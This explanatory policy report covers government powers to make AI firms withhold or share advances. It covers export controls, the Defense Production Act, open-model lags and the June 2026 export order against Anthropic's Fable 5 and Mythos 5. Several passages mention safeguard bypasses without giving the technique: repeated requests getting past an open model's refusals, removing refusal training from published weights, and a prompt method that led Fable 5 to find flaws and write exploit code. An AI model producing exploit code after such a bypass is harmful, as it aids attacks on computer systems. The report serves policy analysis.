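# How governments can compel AI researchers and firms to withhold or share advances

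## What governments try to withhold or share, and from whom

Governments sometimes compel companies and researchers to withhold an advance in artificial intelligence (AI) from rivals or the public, and sometimes to hand it over. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to supply its AI to the military on the government's terms, according to Copp and Duncan's *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

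Both departments relied on laws that were not written for AI. The Defense Department pointed to the Defense Production Act, which President Truman signed in 1950 amid concerns about Korean War supplies, as reported in WTOP News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that stop goods, software and technology from going abroad without permission. Older laws like these fit some AI advances well and others badly, depending on what officials want to control, who they want to have it, and how much force they can use.

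### What an order can cover

An order can cover a model's weights, access to the model as a service, research findings, training methods, test results, computing power and people's skills. These differ most in whether anyone can take them back. A company can switch off a service, and a data centre can stop renting out its machines. The rest mostly can't be taken back once shared, so an order covering them has to come before then to do much good.

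Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer normally keeps them on its own or rented machines. If they leak, anyone who gets a copy can make more, so officials can't know when they have found the last one.

Publishing software can also remove it from export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, and its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats unclassified software as published when the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Published software falls outside the regulations, apart from exceptions such as some encryption software and ready-to-use files for making guns. On that wording, a developer who posts an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and lets people share it freely both gives up the ability to recall it and removes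 it from export control.

Under the same regulations, sending unclassified software abroad does not count as an export if the firm encrypts the file end to end to an approved standard and does not deliberately store it in certain listed countries. But a firm that hands over a key, knowing that it will give someone access to controlled software, needs the same permission as it would to hand over the software itself.

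Most people who use an advanced model never receive its weights. They send requests over the internet to a copy that the developer runs, and the developer can cut off access. Anthropic cut off every customer on the day the June order arrived. Customers keep what they have already received, however, including any answers that a rival has saved to train its own model. Training on another model's answers is called distillation, and it copies part of the original model's ability.

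Research findings and training methods are both knowledge, and they differ mostly in what the holder plans to do with them. A university group usually means to publish its findings, while a company usually keeps its training methods (the choice of data, the settings, the order of the steps) to itself. Whether the export regulations apply depends on the same choice. They do not cover the results of fundamental research, meaning work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions. Once a researcher or company decides to keep a result proprietary, the regulations can cover it. The same discovery may therefore be exempt at a university and controlled at a company. This difference is reasonable because an export rule can protect knowledge only while it is secret.

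Developers and outside testers usually both hold test results. Anthropic reported that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups all tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Officials mostly want to see these results rather than suppress them. People can't be made to forget results they have read, but the results become outdated because each describes one version of a model. Reports that explain how to get past a model's safeguards are harder to handle, because they help both the people fixing the weakness and anyone who wants to exploit it.

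Computing power is the most physical of the seven. Chip companies hold it until they sell the chips to data-centre owners, who often rent it out. An owner can end a rental, but a chip that has gone abroad is much harder to get back. Sellers do keep some control over equipment that needs a licence key to run. If officials impose an export licence requirement after the sale, it also covers later keys, so a buyer abroad can be left with hardware whose key it cannot renew.

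Much of what an experienced researcher knows is tacit knowledge, or skill that documents do not fully convey. Researchers take it with them to their next job and can't give it back, so a government can only try to limit where they work and whom they teach. Under export law, even a conversation can count as a release of technology.

### Who should go without, and who should receive

The most drastic aim is to keep an advance from everyone, including the country's own citizens. Officials can do this by classifying information as secret or by issuing an invention secrecy order, which keeps a patent application from being published. Outside these special cases, a government that tries to silence private researchers entirely soon faces limits under free speech law.

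Keeping an advance from foreigners is legally easier, at least in the United States, where export controls don't cover passing software between two people in the country if neither is a foreign person. The practical difficulty is telling who is foreign. Lawyers writing for the legal commentary site Mondaq noted that Anthropic could not limit Fable 5 to US citizens in June, so an order aimed at foreigners shut out Americans as well. The company later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If that becomes normal, domestic users will also lose some privacy because of controls on foreigners.

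A government that wants an advance for itself may demand information about it or the ability to use it. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act in an order meant to make AI companies share safety test results with the government; President Trump repealed the order in 2025. A company can comply with that kind of demand without changing how it runs its business. In February 2026 the Defense Department instead wanted to use a model inside military systems without limits that its maker had set.

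The last aim is to share an advance with others, whether competitors at home or other countries. Governments have the most experience doing this with patents, especially those on medicines. That experience applies poorly to AI because a patent application describes the invention to the public, while the most valuable parts of an AI model are files and methods that its developer keeps secret.

Some of these aims are compatible. A state that wants a powerful model for its own forces usually also wants to keep it from rivals, and legal commentary on Mondaq interprets American policy in 2026 as an attempt to secure unfettered government use while tightening limits on access abroad. Sharing an advance with others is much harder to reconcile with keeping it from foreigners, because ordering a firm to share it with ten domestic competitors creates ten more places from which it can leak.

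### How hard a government can push

The mildest form of pressure is a request, which a company can legally decline. On June 2, 2026, a White House executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may show certain advanced models to the government before release, for a review of up to 30 days. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Officials also reportedly asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations.

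Sometimes a company restricts access without being asked, and compulsion adds little where its wishes already match the government's. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure deserves some caution because Amodei is the company's chief executive and was defending its record during a dispute.

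Governments can apply more pressure by attaching conditions to money or contracts. According to Amodei, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. A company can refuse such terms, but it then loses the contract, and how much that hurts depends on how much it needs the business. Anthropic's military contract was worth $200 million, according to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*, and by June the company's valuation had passed $900 billion, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

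The loss can spread beyond one contract. In March the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read the designation as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their own contracts with the department. That would affect more than one deal but would not ban customers from dealing with Anthropic altogether. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

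Academics face similar pressure through research funding. The export regulations list typical conditions on government-funded work, such as allowing officials to review papers before publication and block them, or barring non-citizens from the project. A laboratory that depends on federal grants is probably less able to refuse than a company with private investors.

A legal order binds a firm whether or not it agrees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties in a June letter, according to Business Standard, and the company complied while saying publicly that it disagreed. Such orders are weakest on their legal basis, because officials need a statute that covers what they demand. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press in an article carried by WTOP News that no government had ever used the Defense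 Production Act to dictate a company's terms of service. Such an order could still be lawful, but a court would have little precedent to go on.

In practice, the degrees of pressure overlap. Ten days after the White House announced its voluntary review, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Anthropic had already given the government an early look and worked with it on the risks. Lawyers writing for Mondaq reasonably ask how voluntary the review can be when the government can also impose export controls. But if cooperating does not protect a firm from such restrictions, the firm has one less reason to cooperate.

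### The main legal terms

An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or technology may not go to certain countries or people without a licence, which is the government's permission for a transfer. The American rules cover items inside the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. Many covered items need no licence unless a further rule requires one for that item, destination or recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also create a requirement for one named company by writing to it, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It sent one to the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China.

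If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Letting the person inspect the technology or talking to them about it can count as a release. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States. A colleague on a temporary work visa may therefore need a licence to see technology that a colleague with a green card can see without one. A similar rule applies overseas when a foreign firm shares American technology with an employee from a third country.

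Sanctions restrict dealings with a particular country, organisation or person, and can forbid payments and services as well as shipments. Export controls usually apply to particular items, depending on where they are going. The two overlap a good deal. In the United States, for example, the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions, and its rules include export restrictions.

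Prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it is published. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes it as a form of censorship and gives as an example the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish sensitive government material. American courts start from a "heavy presumption" that such a ban is unconstitutional, a Supreme Court phrase quoted in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*. The government can overcome that presumption, but it bears the burden of justifying the ban.

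Unlike an export licence, a compulsory licence lets someone use a patented invention without the patent owner's agreement. South Centre's *Compulsory Licensing* (2021) distinguishes this from government use, where the state authorises one of its own departments to use the invention, directly or through a contractor. Both must meet conditions in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. Until the rules changed in August 2003 to help members supply other countries, a member could issue a compulsory licence only if it mainly supplied the member's own market, according to the Government of Canada's *Compulsory licences under Canada's Access to Medicines Regime*. A compulsory licence removes the patent owner's right to refuse, but it does not by itself make the owner hand over model weights or teach anyone how to train a model.

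The table matches each aim to these tools, most of them American.

| Aim | Legal tools | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep from everyone | Classification; invention secrecy orders; funding terms that let officials block publication; a direct ban on publishing | Courts presume that a direct ban is unconstitutional |
| Keep from foreigners | Export licence requirements, including those for deemed exports; sanctions | Published software and open research fall outside the export rules |
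| Give to the state | Defense Production Act orders; contract terms; government use of patents | The Act is untested as a way to rewrite a firm's terms of service |
| Give to others | Compulsory licences | They cover patented inventions, not secret files or skills |

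## Judging how long an advance can be held back

Before officials pick a legal power, they need to judge whether withholding an advance would add enough time to justify the drawbacks. If a rival would match a model in six months while the model's developer kept selling access, and in nine months if the government stopped the sales, the ban would add only three months. Those months help only if someone uses them, for instance to repair software that the model could help attack.

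An advance can get out by several routes, and the fastest one determines how long a government can hold it back. Keeping a model's weights secret for two years gains little if a rival can use the model's answers to copy most of its ability within six months.

### How an advance gets out

Other developers work on the same problems, and secrecy doesn't stop them from finding the same solution. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a sense of how close the leaders are. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), assuming that each score follows the formula

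score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to all the scores at once puts every model on one scale, even models that have no benchmark in common.

On that scale, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the best available ability was rising by about 0.55 units a year. The gap was therefore equal to a little over four months of progress, so an order that bound only one leading developer would probably delay an advance's spread by months at most. But the scale measures general ability, and a single number can't capture everything a model does. Rivals might take longer to find a single training method, if it were kept secret.

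Distillation needs only access to the model's answers, and it can save a lot of computing. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier one, BERT, and took 3% as much computing to train. A rival that buys access to a closed model would probably save less, because it mostly gets answers, while DistilBERT's makers had BERT itself to work from. A government can slow distillation by cutting off access, which is one of the few ways an order aimed at a service can also protect the knowledge behind it.

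A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model without having to develop it. The developer may not notice the theft, in which case officials will go on believing in a lead that no longer exists. Any estimate of the time gained therefore depends on how secure the developer's computers are, and an export ban does not make them more secure. Staff who change jobs take less with them than a thief would, but what they know can help a rival reach the same advance sooner.

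### Why nobody can recall published weights

Of the ways an advance can spread, publication is the only one the developer chooses, and it cannot be undone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. Others can share copies, run them on private machines that nobody monitors, and remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers got past refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by repeating the request a few times.

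Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective unless governments can ban open-weight models that fail them. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. A ban could keep a model out of mainstream products at home, which might reduce casual misuse, but it would do almost nothing to keep the model from a foreign government that wanted it.

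American regulators have accepted this limit before. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The rule did not cover models whose weights were already published, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a November 2026 measure in which the department moved to drop the entire rule.

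Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which must be things that somebody still controls. The obvious candidates are weights that a developer has not yet published, the chips needed to train a successor or run a model for many users, and access to the closed models that open developers might distil. Controls at these points cannot recall a published model and can only affect what comes after it.

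The American government often cannot control unpublished weights either, because Chinese companies develop many of the leading open models. But in October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's list of export-controlled technologies, most of them aimed at parts of the AI industry, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministries have not yet decided what would count as exporting a model. If the final rules make Chinese companies publish less, open models may fall further behind closed ones than the measurements below suggest.

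### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks by the method that Ho and colleagues describe. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They counted the time since that date as that day's lag.

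The "not significantly better" test is generous to open models. The researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When they instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew to six months.

The true gap may be wider than four months. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index can't count a model that has too few public scores. Four months is therefore better read as the low end of the range than as the middle.

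Officials worried about one danger need a measure specific to it. AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber attacks and found them four to seven months behind closed models. Its first test used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

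The second test was harder. AISI built simulated networks for the models to attack without help, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at cyber attacks even when it was released, so DeepSeek was further behind on this test than "four to seven months" suggests. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders.

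In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, so it has since shrunk, at least on these tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives somewhat longer figures. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That older model was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two that AISI also picked as a match on its short tasks. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in June, so the gap between them looks closer to four months.

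These figures show how fast rivals followed while American companies were selling access to most of their models. To find how much time an order would gain, officials would need to know how much slower rivals would have been without that access, which these studies were not designed to measure.

The lags were also measured during a period of fairly steady progress. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. Some early evidence suggests that open models will take longer to do so. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

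### Estimating the delay from computing costs

The measured lags apply to the strongest open developers. Each year, better data and training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Officials can use the rate of that decline to roughly estimate the lag for a rival with far less computing power.

Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train and a rival can afford a tenth of that. If the computing needed falls by a factor of r each year, the rival must wait

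t = ln(10) / ln(r) years.

With a threefold fall each year, the wait is about 2.1 years. With a sixfold fall, it is about 1.3 years, roughly ten months less, so a ban that looked worthwhile at the slower rate may not be at the faster one.

Nobody knows the rate to within a factor of two. The Epoch AI essay reports published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho and colleagues found faster progress than earlier work did, but their results were broadly consistent with it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues for a much higher figure. The table shows what each rate would mean for the rival with a tenth of the computing.

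| Yearly fall in computing needed | Where the rate comes from | Wait for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Lowest estimate in the Epoch AI essay | 24 years |
| 2-fold | Low end of the essay's 80% range | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Worked example | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Worked example | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | The essay's best guess | 1 year |
| 50-fold | High end of the essay's 80% range | 7 months |
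| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months |
| 300-fold | Highest estimate in the essay | 5 months |

The range is so wide mainly because the data are poor. Developers often don't disclose how much computing they used, and models soon reach top scores on the benchmarks that researchers would need for a long comparison. For each level of ability, MIRI's analyst drew a line through the models that reached it with less computing than any before, then averaged the slopes using weights chosen by judgement. The Epoch AI essay warns that such lines often rest on only a few models and sometimes give absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

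Several well-known estimates cluster near threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that imply the computing needed halves every six to eight months. But one of them, from Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models rather than training them, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Running costs still matter because they determine how many people can use an ability once it is out. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year.

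Two models in Epoch AI's data suggest that the slower estimates of how fast computing needs fall overstate how long an advance can be held back from a capable rival. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 150 on the index. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148, within the margin of error, and used about an eleventh of the computing. If computing needs fell threefold a year, a reduction that large would take more than two years. One pair of models is weak evidence, especially as Epoch AI labels its computing figure for GPT-5 "speculative" and OpenAI may have used more computing than it needed. Still, officials who plan on a two-year lead over a company like Moonshot are probably overestimating the lead.

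The formula also assumes that the rival learns better methods as they appear. A group without experienced researchers could take much longer than the table implies. This is a reason to protect training methods as well as weights, because a leaked method makes the next several models cheaper to train, while stolen weights give away only one model.

How useful a delay is depends on what officials fear. If they want to stay ahead of another country's military, a four-month lead can last indefinitely, since the leader keeps advancing too. If they fear that criminals will get a model capable of serious cyber attacks, the lead no longer helps once an open model has that capability, however much better the closed models are by then.

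### What the delay costs

Holding back an advance first costs the developer sales. The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *Model Panic*, by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models and showed customers that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. President Macron of France similarly warned at the G7 summit that month that a sudden American cut-off would hurt both the economies that build on American models and the companies that sell them.

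The claim that bans push buyers and governments towards rivals is plausible, but a three-week ban is too short to test it. Lawfare reported that Z.ai, a Chinese competitor, released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that anyone could download and run regardless of borders. But Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the ban could only have made it easier to sell. National Law Review puts Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, at about 61% in mid-2026. That is a single figure for one platform, and it doesn't show how much of the use came from customers whom the June order drove away.

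A ban that also covers defenders works against the purpose of the delay. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people who protect computer systems can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Even a two-week ban takes up a noticeable part of a four-month window. In June, American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure had to wait that long before the government let them use Mythos 5 again, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

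Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further and calls for an end to export controls that fail in their aims and do serious unintended harm. That argument is persuasive for abilities that open models already have, because banning the closed version does little to hinder attackers and deprives everyone else of a useful tool. It is weaker for a model well ahead of anything people can download, as Mythos 5 appears to have been. A short delay in releasing such a model, with early access for defenders, could be justified if the government chose those defenders quickly.

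## Ordering a firm to cut off access to a model

Officials who decide that delaying an advance is justified need a power that takes effect before the advance spreads. In the United States, their quickest such power against a private company is the export licence requirement. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreigner receives a product, and the company must comply as soon as the letter arrives. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the June 2026 order to Anthropic as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

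The order took both models offline within hours. Its legal basis is uncertain because it depends on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

### How officials build an export order

The export regulations apply only to commodities, software and technology, so officials must first fit what they want to control into one of those categories. The item also needs a link to the United States, and a foreign-made item can have one if it contains more than a small share of American content, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

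A model that an American company trains and runs in the United States clearly has the link, but its category is less obvious. Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit, since they are the actual technology. In June, however, the department treated the model itself as the controlled item, which it had never done before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

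Officials can then impose the licence requirement by adding an entry to the published control list, which gives each type of item a classification number, or by sending one company an "is informed" letter. A letter lets them skip public comment and avoid writing a definition that works for the whole industry. But other developers get no notice of what the government objects to, and officials may have no published reasons to rely on if someone sues. As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a holding category numbered 0Y521.

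| Route | When it binds | Who gets notice | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | On receipt | One company, in private | Weakest when the item or the type of transfer is new |
| Holding category 0Y521 | After officials settle and publish technical limits | Every developer | Clearer about which models need a licence |
| Permanent list entry | The 2025 entry for weights gave firms four months | Every developer, with a chance to comment | Clear about the item, but does not make access an export |
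| New statute | After Congress passes it | Everyone | Can settle whether access is an export |

Officials also have to define who may not receive the model. They can name countries, organisations or uses, or they can bar every foreign person. A narrow definition lets most customers keep their access, but a buyer in a permitted country can pass on what it gets. Barring every foreign person prevents this but also cuts off allies.

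Finally, officials decide who may still receive the item. They usually do this through licences, which the company applies for case by case. That can work for a firm selling machines to a few dozen buyers, but hardly for one with hundreds of millions of users. The government can instead exempt a list of recipients or withdraw the requirement altogether. Officials can change a letter as easily as they can send one, so they can relax its terms within days, but the company has little protection if they tighten them again.

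### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

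Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, as Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreign persons include organisations incorporated abroad as well as individuals, so the order covered a company in London, a student on a visa in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

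Americans lost access as well because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking locations would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick's threat of penalties made it risky to let in even a few foreigners by mistake.

Business customers would have faced the same difficulty with their own staff. The law firm Steptoe warned that global firms might have to base employees' access to AI tools on citizenship rather than role. An order limited to China, Russia and similar countries would have been easier to apply, since Anthropic could have blocked users by location and payment details. Some people in those countries would have disguised their location, but most customers elsewhere could have kept their access.

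Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Reviewers at the National Security Agency also raised concerns, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

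David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After about two weeks of testing, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company and asking the government to lift the restrictions.

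If those tests are accurate, the Amazon report did not reveal an ability unique to Fable 5. But the tests do not show how much further someone could have pushed the same technique, which officials needed to know before leaving the model online. Lutnick's letter gave no evidence of this either. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

On June 18, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same ability and what would have to change before he lifted the order. With a published rule, Anthropic and its competitors could have known the answers to the last two questions in advance.

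Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology company, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion employed developers in Canada and said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its own product. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it.

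### How the order ended

Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations on a list attached to his new letter, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the full restrictions.

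The model with fewer safeguards became available again first, which makes sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the models. They could check a short list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but not everyone who might sign up for Fable 5.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models. He based the decision on the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day but continued to expand access to Mythos 5 in coordination with the government.

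By then Anthropic had changed the product by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. It also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

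Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to report serious bypasses of those safeguards quickly. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a common industry standard. In his final letter, Lutnick tied the withdrawal to some of these commitments, including one to find and address security risks proactively, according to DW.

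It is hard to tell how much the technical fix mattered. The classifier closed a serious gap if the administration was right, but if the bypass was harmless, as Anthropic said, blocking it did little to reduce the danger and the government gained mainly from the promises. Either way, officials secured a commitment to early access, which the June 2 executive order had left voluntary.

Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims once the controls were gone. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful. Future cases may end the same way, because a company that needs officials' permission to sell its newest product has a strong reason to negotiate, and a customer has little reason to keep suing once it gets the product back.

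### The two powers that Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

A leading AI model plausibly counts as an emerging technology, but the department may not have followed the right procedure for identifying it as one. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the same section requires first. A private letter to one company is not public notice. The government could answer that "interim" controls exist for cases too urgent to wait, but that answer would be more convincing if it had begun the full process afterwards.

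The letter also cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a regulation under the Act. It lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach, or serve the purposes of, military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. He also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

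The government can argue for going beyond those countries because a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account in Singapore or pay someone in France to submit requests. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. If the possibility of an intermediary justified restricting every foreigner, the list of countries would barely limit the government.

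Even if both provisions apply to the models, they allow the department to require a licence only for an export or a similar transfer. Neither provision makes using a model over the internet an export.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. A server in the United States runs the model and sends back an answer, while the weights stay on the server. The same request made from Seattle can be a deemed export only if Anthropic has "released" controlled technology or source code to her.

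In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not by itself reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this to AI and concludes that calling an ordinary exchange with a model a release would stretch the term considerably, because the user never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

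The bureau's own advice on cloud computing also counts against the order. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. WilmerHale quotes the bureau's advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (the export regulations). The bureau reasoned that the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology.

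The government can reasonably distinguish a model from rented computing power. A rented server returns the results of a program the customer chose, while a model can supply knowledge the customer lacked. But this distinction depends on what the model answers, and the June order covered the models regardless of their answers.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to close the gap by extending export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, but by November it had not become law. An unenacted bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt. The bureau's support for the bill weakens the government's position more because, according to WilmerHale, the bureau apparently backed it on the premise that it needed new authority.

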